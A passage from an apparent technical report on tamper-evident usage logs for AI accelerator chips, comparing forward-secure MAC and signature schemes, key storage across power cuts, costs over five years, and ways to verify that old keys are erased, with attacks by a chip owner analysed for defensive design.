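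Magnetic memory (MRAM) and resistive memory (RRAM) keep their data without a battery. MRAM stores a bit as the direction of magnetisation in a thin layer. RRAM stores it by forming or breaking a conducting path through an insulator. A chip could store the chain key in either type, overwrite it at every epoch, and read the latest key after a power cut. OpenTitan's flash seeds could work similarly, since changing either seed would change every key derived from it.

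There is little public evidence on whether these memories keep traces of old keys. In principle, rewriting an MRAM cell flips its magnetisation and should leave little trace of the old value. A trace seems more plausible in RRAM, where the shape of the conducting path can depend on earlier writes. Both guesses need the kind of tests that researchers have run on SRAM. The chip should also read back each new key, because the owner could make the write fail by weakening the power supply or applying a magnetic field.

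The accelerator's manufacturing process probably doesn't support these memories, so a designer could put them in a small security chip, made on an older process, in the same package. That chip should compute the tags itself, because if it sent log keys to the accelerator under a fixed encryption key, an owner who recorded the traffic and later extracted the encryption key could decrypt all the old log keys.

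### A share from the verifier

The missing secret can also come from outside. Dodis, Katz and colleagues (2002), in *Strong Key-Insulated Signature Schemes*, split the work between an exposed device that signs messages and a secure device that holds a master key. To move from period i to period j:

1. The signing device asks the secure device for a partial key.
2. It combines the partial key with its current key to get the key for period j.
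3. It erases the partial key and the key for period i.

The public key stays the same throughout. An adversary who steals the signing keys for some periods cannot forge signatures for the others, whether earlier or later. This protection is stronger than forward security, which covers only earlier periods. In the *strong* version, the secure device cannot forge signatures on its own either, so a company could not plausibly accuse the verifier of inventing the log. The protection fails if an adversary compromises both devices.

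For an AI chip, the verifier would hold the master key and send a share at each restart. Three details need care.

The secure device can issue an old period's key again. Dodis and colleagues present this as an advantage because it lets an honest user sign documents for earlier dates. But the owner of a logging chip could use it to rewrite old log entries, so the verifier must refuse to issue the same share twice.

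The chip also has to prove its identity when it requests a share. Dodis and colleagues warn that a thief who finds a stored authentication key can impersonate the device at later updates. They suggest having the user supply a password or biometric each time, but the chip has no trustworthy user to do this. It has to rely on its identity key, so an owner who reads the root secret can request future shares.

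Finally, the owner can record every share sent to the chip. If the encryption on these messages depends only on the root secret, the owner can decrypt them all by reading that secret later. L.O.C.K. avoids this for the access keys that outsiders send to a drive. The sender encrypts them with one of the drive's temporary public keys, and OCP requires the drive never to store them persistently.

A chip that waits for a share cannot log until the verifier responds. For a disconnected cluster, the verifier could leave a sealed device on site with enough shares for, say, 200 restarts, and have it destroy each share after use. The device would be in the owner's building, but it could use an older manufacturing process with on-chip flash and have much heavier tamper protection. One device could serve many accelerators.

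### Two power cuts and a break-in

A combined design could use a random value from the chip and a share from the verifier, with hourly evolution in between. At each start:

1. The chip generates a random value c and a temporary key pair.
2. It encrypts c to the verifier's public key and signs the result together with its temporary public key. It then clears its identity key.
3. The verifier records the session and the time. It returns a random share v, encrypted to the temporary public key, and signs this reply together with the chip's message.
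4. The chip checks the signature and computes the session's first key as HMAC(c, v). It erases c, v, the temporary private key and the random numbers it used to encrypt c.

The chip does no AI work until step 4 is complete. Signing both messages together in step 3 prevents an owner who already has the root secret from substituting their own values in transit.

Suppose two power cuts divide the chip's operation into three sessions, covering epochs 1 to 4, epochs 5 to 7, and epoch 8 onward. In epoch 10, the owner extracts K₁₀ and the root secret. The owner also has a copy of everything that ever left the chip, and the verifier has not yet collected any entries.

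K₁₀ lets them forge epoch 10 and later epochs. They cannot use it to recover K₈ or K₉, which the chip has erased. The recorded start messages contain c and v only in encrypted form, and the temporary keys for v no longer exist. The root secret lets the owner sign new start messages, but the verifier has already registered the three real sessions. Epochs 1 to 9 therefore stay protected.

The power failed in epochs 4 and 7 before the chip could write their closing entries, so the owner can delete entries from the end of either epoch and claim that the power failed earlier. The owner still cannot alter the entries. The verifier should count the time between the last surviving entry and the next registration as unexplained.

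Other designs give different results for the same two power cuts and the same break-in, assuming that erasure works:

| Where the log key comes from after a restart | Epochs still protected |
|---|---|
| Fixed calculation from the root secret | None |
| Flash backup, encrypted under a key from the root secret | None |
| Random key, certified but not registered | None |
| Fuse seed, replaced once at the second power cut | 1–7 |
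| Battery-backed or rewritable on-chip memory | 1–9 |
| Random key and verifier's share, registered at each start | 1–9 |

The combined design can also recover if the owner obtains K₆ in epoch 6 but not the root secret. The owner can then forge epochs 6 and 7, but the restart before epoch 8 brings in new values of c and v that they cannot read, so later epochs are safe again. If the key instead continued across restarts in battery-backed memory, the owner could forge every epoch from 6 onwards.

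If the owner instead obtains only the root secret in epoch 6, they cannot forge tags in the current session. But they can pretend the chip has restarted, register a session with their own keys, and discard the real log while the chip keeps working. Epochs 1 to 5 stay protected. The real session then appears to end without a closing entry, as if the chip had crashed, so a verifier should investigate any chip that seems to crash more often than its neighbours.

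## The cost of evolving keys on a chip

Evolving a MAC key every hour for five years takes about a tenth of a second of computing in total. Signatures that anyone can check take thousands of times longer, but still only a few minutes. Storing a changing secret so that it survives a power loss is harder for an accelerator than either computation.

### A MAC chain in hardware

An hourly epoch with one short entry takes three HMACs, one each for the tag key, the tag and the next chain key. Caliptra's engine computes each HMAC in 310 clock cycles, so an epoch takes 930. The 43,800 epochs in five years take 41 million cycles, or 0.1 seconds at 400 MHz. These figures assume that hardware feeds the engine directly. If firmware feeds it, CHIPS Alliance lists 1,932 cycles for each HMAC, most of them spent moving data in, and the five-year total rises to 0.6 seconds.

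Masking the engine against power-measurement attacks adds about 10% to the time. Key evolution also helps, because these attacks usually combine many measurements of the same key. CHIPS Alliance collected between 20,000 and 200,000 measurements when it checked its signature engine for leaks, whereas the owner can measure a key that lasts an hour only once or twice. The benefit disappears if restarting the chip brings back the same key, because the owner can then repeat the measurement as often as they like.

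The circuit is small too. Engineers measure area in gate equivalents, each the size of a four-transistor logic gate. One masked circuit in Caliptra, which computes integrity tags for encrypted data, takes about 47,000 gate equivalents, or 190,000 transistors. An HMAC engine may well be larger, but one ten times that size would use only 0.002% of the H100's transistors. A chip with a block like Caliptra already has an HMAC engine.

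Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal (2026), in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*, object that to check one entry in a log with evolving keys, a verifier must derive every key before it. They prefer a *Merkle tree*, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until a single root remains. To check one entry among 10,000, a verifier needs only the root and about 14 other hashes. Their Python prototype took around 22 milliseconds per check on a workstation.

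The objection matters little for hourly keys. Deriving all 43,800 takes 34 milliseconds on Caliptra's own engine, and 44 microseconds for a verifier that computes a billion HMACs a second. A Merkle tree also needs a trusted place for its root. But evolving keys and Merkle trees work well together if a chip writes thousands of entries per epoch, because it can build a tree over them and tag only the root. An auditor could then check a few entries without seeing the rest.

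### Lists and chains of signing keys

Anyone who can check a MAC chain can also forge it, so a log that third parties must be able to trust needs signatures. With ordinary signatures, a signer can disown a document by leaking their own key, as Malkin, Micciancio and Miner (2002) point out in *Efficient Generic Forward-Secure Signatures with an Unbounded Number of Time Periods*. A company that disliked its log entries could extract the chip's private key, publish it, and blame the entries on a rival. In a *forward-secure signature scheme*, the private key evolves while the public key stays the same, so the company could disown only entries from the current epoch onwards.

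The simplest scheme, which Ross Anderson proposed in 1997, uses a list of keys:

1. Before delivery, the chip generates a key pair for every epoch.
2. It uses a master key to sign a certificate for each public key and its epoch number.
3. It destroys the master private key.
4. In each epoch, it signs with that epoch's private key, attaches the certificate, and then destroys the private key.

Caliptra has an engine for P-384, a widely used elliptic-curve signature scheme. Generating a key pair takes 909,648 cycles and signing takes 932,990, so preparing 43,800 certified keys takes 202 seconds. The private keys take up 2.1 megabytes, eight times the size of the data memory of Caliptra's processor.

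*Simple Forward-Secure Signatures From Any Signature Scheme* (Krawczyk, 2001) removed the need to store all the private keys in advance. The chip keeps a seed, from which it computes the current epoch's key pair and the next seed. During set-up it runs through all the seeds once to make the certificates, then returns to the first seed. At each update it destroys the old private key and the old seed. The secrets take up 80 bytes, and only public data grows with the number of epochs.

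That public data is 8.4 megabytes of certificates. Malkin and colleagues note that it still needs protection, because anyone who alters it can stop the device from producing valid signatures. On an accelerator, it would probably sit in flash that the owner controls. The manufacturer could give the verifier a copy before delivery, so the owner would gain nothing by damaging the original.

The master key is the most dangerous secret in either version. If the owner recovered it from a remaining trace, they could certify new keys for any epoch, even if the chip had fully erased every other secret.

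The chip can avoid both the master key and the list by using a chain of certificates. It uses each epoch's private key to certify a fresh key for the next epoch, then destroys the old key. Malkin and colleagues dismiss a scheme of this type as very inefficient because each signature has to carry every certificate since the start. That is a serious problem for a signed letter, but a log's reader collects all the certificates once, along with the entries. However, if one certificate goes missing, the reader cannot verify anything after it.

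### Squaring a secret

Mihir Bellare and Sara Miner's 1999 scheme evolves the private key by repeated squaring. The chip multiplies two secret primes to get a public modulus N and picks a set of random secret numbers. For T epochs, it squares each secret number T + 1 times modulo N to get the public key. At every update, it squares each secret number once modulo N and overwrites the old value. Undoing an update means taking a square root modulo N, which is as hard as finding the primes.

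To sign in epoch j, the chip squares a random number R a total of T + 1 − j times to get Y. It hashes Y, the epoch number and the entry to get a string of bits c₁, c₂ and so on. It then multiplies R by each secret number whose bit is 1, which gives Z. The signature is Y and Z, and the verifier checks that

Z^(2^(T+1−j)) = Y × ∏ Uᵢ^(cᵢ) mod N,

where the Uᵢ are the numbers in the public key.

At current security levels, N needs about 3,072 bits and the chip must store at least 128 secret numbers, a total of 48 kilobytes that it must overwrite at every update. In the early epochs of a five-year log, signing and checking would each take more than 40,000 squarings. The primes must also be erased after set-up, since anyone who recovers them can take the square roots and forge every epoch. A later scheme by Gene Itkis and Leonid Reyzin signs and verifies much faster, but its updates slow down as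 the number of epochs grows. For 1,000 epochs, Malkin and colleagues estimate that each of these updates takes about a thousand times as much work as one in their own scheme.

### A tree of seeds

Malkin and colleagues' scheme works with any signature algorithm. Its building block is the *sum composition*, which joins two schemes into one that covers the epochs of both. The joint public key is a hash of the two separate public keys. Repeating the step produces a tree. With four epochs, it works as follows:

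1. The chip splits a random seed into a left seed for epochs 1 and 2 and a right seed for epochs 3 and 4. It splits the left seed into s₁ and s₂.
2. It computes all four public keys and hashes them in pairs up to a single root, which is the public key for the whole log. It keeps only the private key for epoch 1, s₂, the right seed and some public hashes.
3. After epoch 1, it destroys that private key, generates the next one from s₂, and destroys s₂.
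4. After epoch 2, it destroys the current private key and splits the right seed into s₃ and s₄. It generates the private key for epoch 3, then destroys s₃ and the right seed.
5. After epoch 3, it does the same with s₄.

Each signature includes the public keys and hashes that connect it to the root.

In a MAC chain, a trace of K₃ left by incomplete erasure compromises every epoch from 3 onwards. In the tree, a trace of epoch 3's private key compromises only epoch 3, but a trace of a seed compromises every epoch below it. For the seed of a large tree's right half, that is tens of thousands of epochs. The chip should therefore erase seeds at least as carefully as private keys. Because each new key comes from a stored seed, the chip never needs two private keys at once and can destroy the old one before it starts computing the next.

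Five years of hourly epochs need a tree with 16 levels, which has room for 65,536. With P-384 keys, the chip holds at most 560 bytes of secrets and each signature takes 1,248 bytes. An average update generates about eight key pairs and takes 18 milliseconds. The slowest update comes halfway through the tree, after three years and nine months, when the chip has to generate 32,768 key pairs, which takes 75 seconds. Malkin and colleagues suggest spreading this work over the preceding epochs, which would need roughly 8 kilobytes of extra memory.

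Setting up the tree takes two and a half minutes. That is tolerable once in a factory, but an accelerator without rewritable storage needs a new key at every restart. The full version of the scheme, known as MMM after its three designers, starts much faster. A small top tree signs the roots of a series of trees that cover one epoch, then two, then four, and so on. The chip builds each tree just before it needs it, so nobody has to choose the number of epochs in advance. With a top tree of 256 keys, set-up takes about 0.6 seconds on Caliptra's engine. However, the signature grows to about 1,950 bytes by the fifth year, and the verifier has to check two signatures for each entry.

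### Signatures made from hashes

A large quantum computer could compute a P-384 private key from the public key, or factor N. Erasing old keys would not help, since the attacker could reconstruct them from public data. This matters only for entries that the verifier has not yet collected, but a log that stays in the owner's building for years may still hold uncollected entries when such a computer is built.

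The best-understood signatures that resist this attack use only a hash function. Suppose a chip has to sign four bits. Beforehand, it hashes a secret value 15 times and publishes the result. To sign the number 6, it reveals the secret value hashed six times, and the verifier hashes that nine more times and compares the result with the published one. A 256-bit message needs 64 such hash chains, plus three for a checksum that stops a forger from signing a different message by hashing the revealed values further. Each set of chains can safely sign only one message.

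XMSS puts many of these one-time keys under a single tree of hashes. With 65,536 keys, a signature is 2,692 bytes long. Making one key involves about 1,000 steps along the chains, each of which takes three hash calls. At 158 cycles per call, the figure CHIPS Alliance lists for hashing two blocks of data, making a key takes roughly half a million cycles, fewer than making a P-384 key pair. A typical implementation computes about eight keys per update to keep the tree ready, and stores a few kilobytes of seeds and hashes.

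XMSS is forward-secure only if its seed evolves. Many implementations derive every one-time key from one fixed seed, and anyone who extracts that seed can forge the whole log. Caliptra can verify signatures of a closely related type, LMS, but cannot make them, so it would also need new hardware or firmware to sign with XMSS.

Reusing a one-time key is a serious risk on a chip that the owner can restart. If a restart restores an old state, the chip may sign two different entries with the same key, and the owner can combine the revealed values to forge signatures on other entries. The safest response to a restart is to discard the key tree and build a new one.

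### BAF and LogFAS

Some schemes exploit the fact that the same device signs every entry in a log. In Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2012), in *BAF and FI-BAF*, the signer avoids expensive arithmetic altogether. It holds two secret numbers, aⱼ and bⱼ, and signs entry Dⱼ by computing

sⱼ = aⱼ × H(Dⱼ, rⱼ, j) + bⱼ mod q,

where H is a hash function, rⱼ a random-looking value and q a large prime. It adds sⱼ to a running total, hashes aⱼ and bⱼ to get the next pair, and destroys the old pair along with the old total. One short total then authenticates the whole log, which also prevents an intruder from cutting off the end.

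Yavuz and colleagues measured 10 microseconds to sign an entry on a server processor, compared with 6 for a MAC-based log and 1,020 for ordinary elliptic-curve signatures. The fast signing shifts work to the verifier, which takes 740 microseconds to check each entry, compared with 6 for the MAC-based log, and needs a public key with about four numbers per entry. At 256 bits per number, the key takes up 5.6 megabytes for a five-year hourly log, or 56 gigabytes for ten thousand chips. A single damaged entry also makes the whole log fail verification without showing which entry is damaged. The FI-BAF variant can identify the entry because it also keeps individual signatures, but this doubles the signing time.

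BAF would be easy to break on a chip that could reuse a key after a restart. Two different entries signed with the same aⱼ and bⱼ give two equations in those two unknowns. The owner can solve them with simple algebra and hash the results forward to get every later key, without opening the chip.

LogFAS makes the opposite trade-off, with faster verification but more storage for the signer. *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-Only Cryptographic Schemes for Secure Audit Logging* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2012) presents the design, in which the verifier needs only a handful of slow operations however long the log is. Checking 10,000 entries took 98 milliseconds, compared with 20 seconds for BAF and 20 milliseconds for MACs. But the signer has to store precomputed values for every future entry. With the value sizes used in the paper, a log with one entry an hour for five years needs about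 66 megabytes, more than the H100's 50-megabyte second-level cache.

LogFAS is also broken. Hartung attacked it along with BM-FssAgg and AR-FssAgg, which belong to the family of aggregate signatures that Ma and Tsudik developed for logs. All three schemes had published proofs. BAF was not among them, but it comes from the same team as LogFAS and has the same kind of proof, so a chipmaker should want independent analysis before relying on it.

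The next table compares the schemes over 43,800 epochs, with one entry per epoch. All of them use P-384 or HMAC except XMSS, BAF and the squaring scheme.

| Scheme | Secrets held | Work per update | Signature or tag | Secrets to destroy at each update | Resists quantum attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC chain | 64 bytes | 2 HMACs | 32 bytes | Chain key, tag key | Yes |
| Stored list of keys | 2.1 MB | A deletion | 288 bytes | One private key | No |
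| Krawczyk's seed | 80 bytes | 1 key pair | 288 bytes | Private key, seed | No |
| Squaring | 48 KB | 128 squarings | 768 bytes | All 128 numbers | No |
| Tree of seeds | Up to 560 bytes | 8 key pairs on average | 1,248 bytes | Private key, used seeds | No |
| XMSS, evolving seed | A few KB | About 8 one-time keys | 2,692 bytes | One-time key, used seeds | Yes |
| BAF | 128 bytes | 2 hashes | 64 bytes for the whole log | Both numbers, old total | No |

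The designer can make the lists and trees quantum-resistant by replacing P-384 with ML-DSA, a standard post-quantum signature for which Caliptra has an engine. At ML-DSA's highest security level, each signature in the 16-level tree would take about 10.8 kilobytes, and all the signatures in the five-year log would take about 470 megabytes.

### Five years of hourly epochs

Suppose a chip runs for five years without a restart and writes one short entry an hour. On Caliptra's engines at 400 MHz, the totals are roughly as follows:

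| Scheme | Engine time | Longest single step | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC chain | 0.1 seconds | 2.3 microseconds | 1.4 MB |
| Stored list of keys | 5 minutes | 202 seconds, at set-up | 12.6 MB |
| Krawczyk's seed | 7 minutes | 202 seconds, at set-up | 12.6 MB |
| Chain of certificates | 5 minutes | 7 milliseconds | 12.6 MB |
| Tree of seeds | 18 minutes | 149 seconds, at set-up | 55 MB |

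The data column includes tags, signatures and certificates but not the log entries. Even the tree's 18 minutes of computation is less than a thousandth of a per cent of five years, and it runs on the security block, so it takes no time from the accelerator's main processors. Ten thousand chips using the tree would send 550 gigabytes in five years, which is very little for a data centre.

Verification is also manageable. A verifier who computes a billion HMACs a second can check five years of MAC tags from ten thousand chips in under two seconds. The chain of certificates needs two signature checks per epoch, or 876 million in all. At a millisecond each, they take ten days on one processor core, or about four hours on a 64-core server. The tree needs half as many signature checks.

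For a log that third parties must be able to check, the chain of certificates looks like the best of these options. It holds only one 48-byte private key between updates and needs no long set-up, so restarts are quick. The tree is better if auditors will see only excerpts, or if gaps are likely, because each of its signatures can be verified without the others.

### How long an epoch should be

The length of an epoch limits how much past work an owner can hide after a break-in. The table shows how much computation ten thousand H100-class chips can do in one epoch, as a share of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It also shows how long the key updates take with a MAC chain.

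| Epoch | Epochs in five years | Work in one epoch | Engine time for key updates over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 158 million | 0.00004% | 4 minutes |
| Minute | 2.6 million | 0.002% | 4 seconds |
| Hour | 43,800 | 0.14% | 0.07 seconds |
| Day | 1,825 | 3.5% | 3 milliseconds |
| Week | 261 | 24% | Under a millisecond |
| Quarter | 20 | 315% | Under a millisecond |

Hourly epochs are short enough to protect against an owner hiding a large training run, but quarterly epochs, which 16 fuse slots could support, are too long because three runs at the threshold fit in one. To hide that much, the owner would have to extract the keys of all ten thousand chips within the same epoch, which is far easier in three months than in an hour.

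With a MAC chain, the chip could use much shorter epochs. One-second epochs would keep its HMAC engine busy for about a millionth of the time. Verification becomes a burden only when epochs are around a millisecond long. Recomputing the keys for ten thousand chips would then take 36 days at a billion HMACs a second.

The amount of data becomes a problem sooner. Evolving the key protects only what the chip has already tagged, so a shorter epoch helps only if the chip also records its usage more often. An entry every second, with 32 bytes of content and a 32-byte tag, adds up to 10 gigabytes per chip in five years. With an aggregate tag like Ma and Tsudik's, the chip can send one running tag an hour instead of a tag with every entry. If it also shortens each entry to an eight-byte count, the total falls to about 1.3 gigabytes.

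Longer epochs suit signatures better, because a chain of certificates would produce 45 gigabytes per chip with one-second epochs, compared with 760 megabytes with one-minute epochs. A designer can combine the two methods by running a MAC chain with one-minute epochs and signing a hash of the day's log every midnight. The MAC chain would let an owner rewrite only about a minute of the log after a break-in, and the signature would prevent the verifier from altering a day's log after it closed. The chip would have to keep the day's running hash inside its security block, where the owner could not replace it.

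### What an accelerator is short of

Die area is not the constraint, because even the 2.1 megabytes of stored private keys would need only about 100 million SRAM transistors, or 0.13% of the transistors in an H100.

Protecting that much memory is harder. For the chip to clear it without a clock, the designer would have to encrypt the list under a key in flip-flops. Each deletion would then require a new encryption key, and the chip would have to re-encrypt the remaining private keys or arrange them in a tree, as SafetyPin does. The other schemes, apart from the squaring scheme and LogFAS, avoid this because their secrets fit in a few kilobytes or less.

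An accelerator mainly lacks rewritable storage that survives a power cut, and all of these schemes still need it. A power cut erases a 64-byte MAC state as well as a 2.1-megabyte list. Making and certifying a new P-384 key after a restart takes only about 5 milliseconds, so the main drawback is having to rely on the verifier to register it.

A companion security chip with its own flash would remove that dependence but limit how often the key could change. Embedded flash typically withstands 10,000 to 100,000 rewrites in the same place. Over five years, saving a new key every hour takes 43,800 rewrites, which only the more durable flash would survive, and saving one every minute takes 2.6 million. The chip could spread the writes over many locations, but each location might then keep a trace of an old key. It could instead evolve the key every minute in registers and save it to flash once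 a day. After a power cut, it would resume from the saved key, and an owner who extracted that key could rewrite up to a full day of log entries, back to the last save.

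## How an outsider could know that old keys are gone

A chip can easily prove that it holds a key by using it to tag a random number from the verifier. No such test shows that a key no longer exists, because a chip that destroyed K₃ and a chip that hid a copy can respond identically to every challenge.

In the L.O.C.K. design for storage drives, published by OCP, a user who changes an access key can confirm that the change worked. The drive can return a hash computed from the new key and a random number the user supplied. The drive's firmware should also destroy the old encrypted record, which the old access key still opens, but this test does not show whether it did.

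A verifier therefore needs indirect evidence for three claims: that the design erases old keys, that this particular chip follows the design, and that nobody kept a copy of the keys made earlier or elsewhere. The log is exposed if any of these claims is false.

| Evidence | Does the design erase? | Does this chip follow the design? | Are there copies elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed report from the chip | No evidence | Some, if the hardware is honest | No evidence |
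| Laboratory certification | Yes, against the attacks tried | For the samples tested | Little evidence |
| Simulation and formal checking | Yes, for the logic | No evidence | No evidence |
| Scans of sampled chips | No evidence | Yes, statistically | No evidence |
| Proof of secure erasure | No evidence | Some, if the memory size is known | No evidence |

### A signed report from the chip

The signed report from a L.O.C.K. drive covers both of its epoch keys, but the information about the hard key in fuses is more trustworthy than the information about the soft key in flash. The drive's firmware indicates whether it has erased the soft key, and the Caliptra security block copies that into the report. Caliptra determines the hard key's state itself. Permanent boot code supplies the details once after each cold reset, before any replaceable firmware runs, so malware in the later firmware cannot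 misreport them. If last quarter's report showed 12 erasures left and the current one shows 11, a verifier has evidence that the drive has used up a seed.

A logging chip could sign a similar report at the end of each epoch, confirming that K₃'s slot now holds something else. Hardware should check the slot, because the owner may control the firmware. Even an accurate report covers only the places the hardware inspects, so it would miss a copy of K₁ that an interrupt left on the processor's stack.

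The signature is a further weakness because an owner who reads the root secret can compute the chip's identity key and sign false reports on an ordinary computer. Reports that the verifier received before the owner read the secret are still good evidence, but a verifier who can receive an hourly report could also receive a hash of the log with it. K₃ would then be useless to a forger whether or not the chip erased it. In a disconnected cluster, the reports stay on the owner's disk with the log, and an owner with the identity key can replace them. Signed reports are therefore better at finding chips that accidentally failed to erase their keys than at catching an owner who has broken into a chip.

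### Laboratories and circuit checks

In certification, an independent laboratory examines a product against a standard such as FIPS 140-3 or Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. According to *OpenTitan*, a page by lowRISC, the non-profit company that hosts the project, engineers designed OpenTitan to meet the requirements of both. Laboratories examine real samples as well as documents, so certification provides some evidence about the chip as built. But a laboratory has a limited budget for each product, while the owner of ten thousand accelerators has years and plenty of spare chips. The Intel security module that a graduate student broke in 2020 was certified. The zeroization rules also concern what a chip writes, so a chip can satisfy them while its worn transistors still show traces of an old key.

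OCP expects L.O.C.K. products to go through an outside review, S.A.F.E., which checks whether the maker integrated the block correctly and whether the drive's firmware calls it correctly. A logging chip would need the same review, because a sound key vault does not help if the firmware never issues the command to clear K₃.

Engineers can also check a circuit before it is manufactured, for example with *information-flow tracking*, which marks a secret in a simulated circuit and follows everything computed from it. IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* (2025) summarises a study that applied this method to OpenTitan's fuse controller. Rizzo and Oberg explain in *Security verification of an open source hardware root of trust* that the team tested whether the key that scrambles the fuse contents could appear at the controller's outputs. The key never appeared there unscrambled,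 but intermediate values from the scrambling calculation appeared at the output of the scrambling circuit inside the controller. The team judged the risk low because the controller's outer boundary still protected these values, but OpenTitan fixed the leak.

According to UC San Diego's *Putting a Name to a Face*, the weakness was common but had no entry in the public catalogue kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. Two members of the team contributed an entry, which MITRE published in April 2025. MITRE's *Weaknesses in the 2025 CWE Most Important Hardware Weaknesses List* includes the weakness as an expert pick. The main list includes the failure to clear secrets before something else reuses the memory, the fault that would leave K₃ in a hash engine.

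The OpenTitan study examined where a permanent key could travel, so it is not evidence that the chip erases temporary ones. Engineers could use the same method to test erasure by marking K₃, simulating the end of epoch 3, and looking for anything derived from K₃ that remained. The tool would also flag K₄, because the chip computes K₄ from K₃, so the engineers would have to exempt the final HMAC output but keep tracking the intermediate hash values.

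ZeroRISC's simulations test fuse erasure directly. They pick partitions and addresses at random, issue an erase command, and check that the erased words contain only ones and that protected partitions are unchanged.

Simulation tests a circuit model only on the cases that someone runs, whereas *formal verification* uses mathematics to cover all of the model's behaviours. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) reports that simulation revealed an encryption engine that did not properly clear its key registers, and that formal verification revealed a path through which software could read shares of an encryption key. Organisers of hacking competitions usually plant flaws for the teams to find, so these results show what the methods can catch but not how common the flaws are in products.

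A formal proof also depends on its axioms. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018) describes a small device that proves to an outsider what software it contains. The device must leave no trace of its key after a reset, and the proof of this assumes that a reset sets every register to zero. That axiom is reasonable when the adversary is malware, but someone has to test it when the adversary controls the voltage and the clock.

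### Comparing chips with the published design

If a design is secret, outsiders have to work out from its behaviour how it erases data. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) did this for the confidential-computing mode of NVIDIA's GPUs, which protects a customer's data from the host. The researchers traced calls backwards through the driver to find what triggers a memory wipe. They found that in this mode a security processor does the wiping instead of the usual copy engine, because the security processor accepts signed commands. Tracing the driver can show which commands the software sends, but not whether the silicon keeps a copy of a key.

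OpenTitan publishes its circuit source, so anyone can check whether it includes the key wipe. But the fuse memory is a proprietary block, and OpenTitan acknowledges that security depends on it as well as on the open controller. Nor does publishing the source prove that the manufactured chip matches it. To check that, an inspector has to remove a chip's layers one at a time, photograph each, and compare the photographs with the design. Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an open research problem.

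The inspection destroys the chip, so the verifier can examine only a sample. If a fraction f of the chips differ from the design, a random sample of n includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Suppose the owner has hidden 1,000 altered chips among 10,000, enough to reach the EU's threshold in about 290 days. A verifier who scanned 29 chips would have a 95% chance of including an altered one. If only 100 were altered, the verifier would have to scan about 300 for the same chance, but those 100 chips would need almost eight years to reach the threshold. A modest sample is enough to deter large-scale substitution, provided that the scan recognises every alteration and that the verifier picks the chips after installation, so that the owner cannot swap them.

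A scan does not show which firmware a chip runs. The verifier can check this by comparing the chip's DICE identity, which changes with the firmware, against the one expected for the published version.

### Making a device fill its memory

A *proof of secure erasure* takes a different approach. Instead of asking whether a device has deleted something, the verifier gives it so much new data that it has no room for anything else. The basic version, by Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, has two steps:

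1. The verifier sends random bits, exactly as many as the device's writable memory can hold.
2. The device stores them and sends them all back.

Random bits cannot be compressed, so a device that returns them all must have overwritten everything else. To shorten the reply, Perito and Tsudik have the device return a MAC of the data instead. A plain hash would be unsafe because the device could compute it as the bits arrived, without storing them. The MAC uses the last bits to arrive as its key, so the device cannot start computing it until it has stored the rest. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and computing the fastest MAC took 28.

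The argument fails if the device has more memory than the verifier thinks. The definition in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) requires the verified data to be as large as all of the device's writable memory. These protocols aim to remove malware, for which a few spare bytes rarely matter, but a log key fits in 32 bytes. One version of Perito and Tsudik's protocol uses 274 bytes of working memory, enough for eight such keys, though they suggest including that memory in the check.

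*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven protocols on three microcontrollers. The fastest protocol that guaranteed full erasure took 1.9 seconds to erase 8 kilobytes. As configured, the three protocols with the strongest security proofs guaranteed erasure of only 90% of the memory. The remaining 10% of an 8-kilobyte memory could hold 25 log keys.

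Two other assumptions are hard to meet on an accelerator. Perito and Tsudik assume that nobody has modified the hardware, and note that software methods cannot work otherwise. They also assume that the device gets no outside help. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) point out in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that a device can defeat most of these protocols by passing the calculation to another machine. Their own protocols require only that outside communication be slow, but an accelerator is connected to its neighbours by some of the fastest links in computing.

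De Oliveira Nunes, ElDefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *PURE*, instead use verified attestation hardware to prove that a device has erased its memory, so the verifier has to trust the hardware again. Gil-Pons and colleagues say that this line of work does not aim at erasure that withstands laboratory forensics.

On a logging chip, the technique might still help clear the security processor's data memory, where a firmware fault could have left an old key. It could not check a key vault like Caliptra's, because the device must read its memory back to answer, and firmware cannot read keys in the vault.

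### Copies outside the chip

None of this evidence covers a key that someone recorded elsewhere. A factory worker who wrote down K₀ can compute K₃ however well the chip erased K₀. OCP's threat model for storage drives includes adversaries who obtain secrets a device shares with an outside party, and adversaries who steal crash dumps from a working drive and later steal the drive. A logging chip's owner doesn't need to steal the dumps or the chip. If a crash dump from epoch 1 contained K₁, that copy is already on the owner's disk, and the chip has no trace of it.

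The verifier's copy of K₀ is just as dangerous. A verifier who has checked epochs 1 to 4 can reduce the risk by keeping K₅ and destroying the earlier keys, so that a thief could forge entries only from epoch 5 onwards. They should also keep a hash of the checked log, since they can no longer recompute its tags. The owner then has to trust that the verifier destroyed K₀, because the verifier cannot prove this any better than the chip can prove that it erased its own old keys.

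If the chip generates its first key internally, the factory has no key to record. The verifier then has to trust the maker's random number generator instead of its record-keeping. A dishonest maker could build a generator that encrypts a counter under a key the maker knows. The output would pass statistical tests for randomness, but the maker could predict it.

Caliptra lets the host mix random data into the generator, and a verifier could similarly contribute a share of the random data for a log key. But if that share arrives encrypted to a temporary key that the same generator produced, anyone who can predict the generator can work out the temporary private key and decrypt the share from recorded traffic. At least one share must therefore enter the chip privately, for instance in a guarded room before delivery.

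Several parties could each enter a random share there, and the chip could combine the shares so that anyone missing one knows nothing about the key. If one honest party then destroys their share, the others cannot reconstruct the key. L.O.C.K. similarly keeps data locked until every designated party has supplied a key.

Splitting the first key works better with signatures than with MACs. To check MAC tags, someone would have to reassemble K₀, recreating the copy the split was meant to prevent. With signatures, the shares determine the private key and the chip publishes only the public key. The parties still have to trust the chip not to leak the combined key.

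### A national regulator

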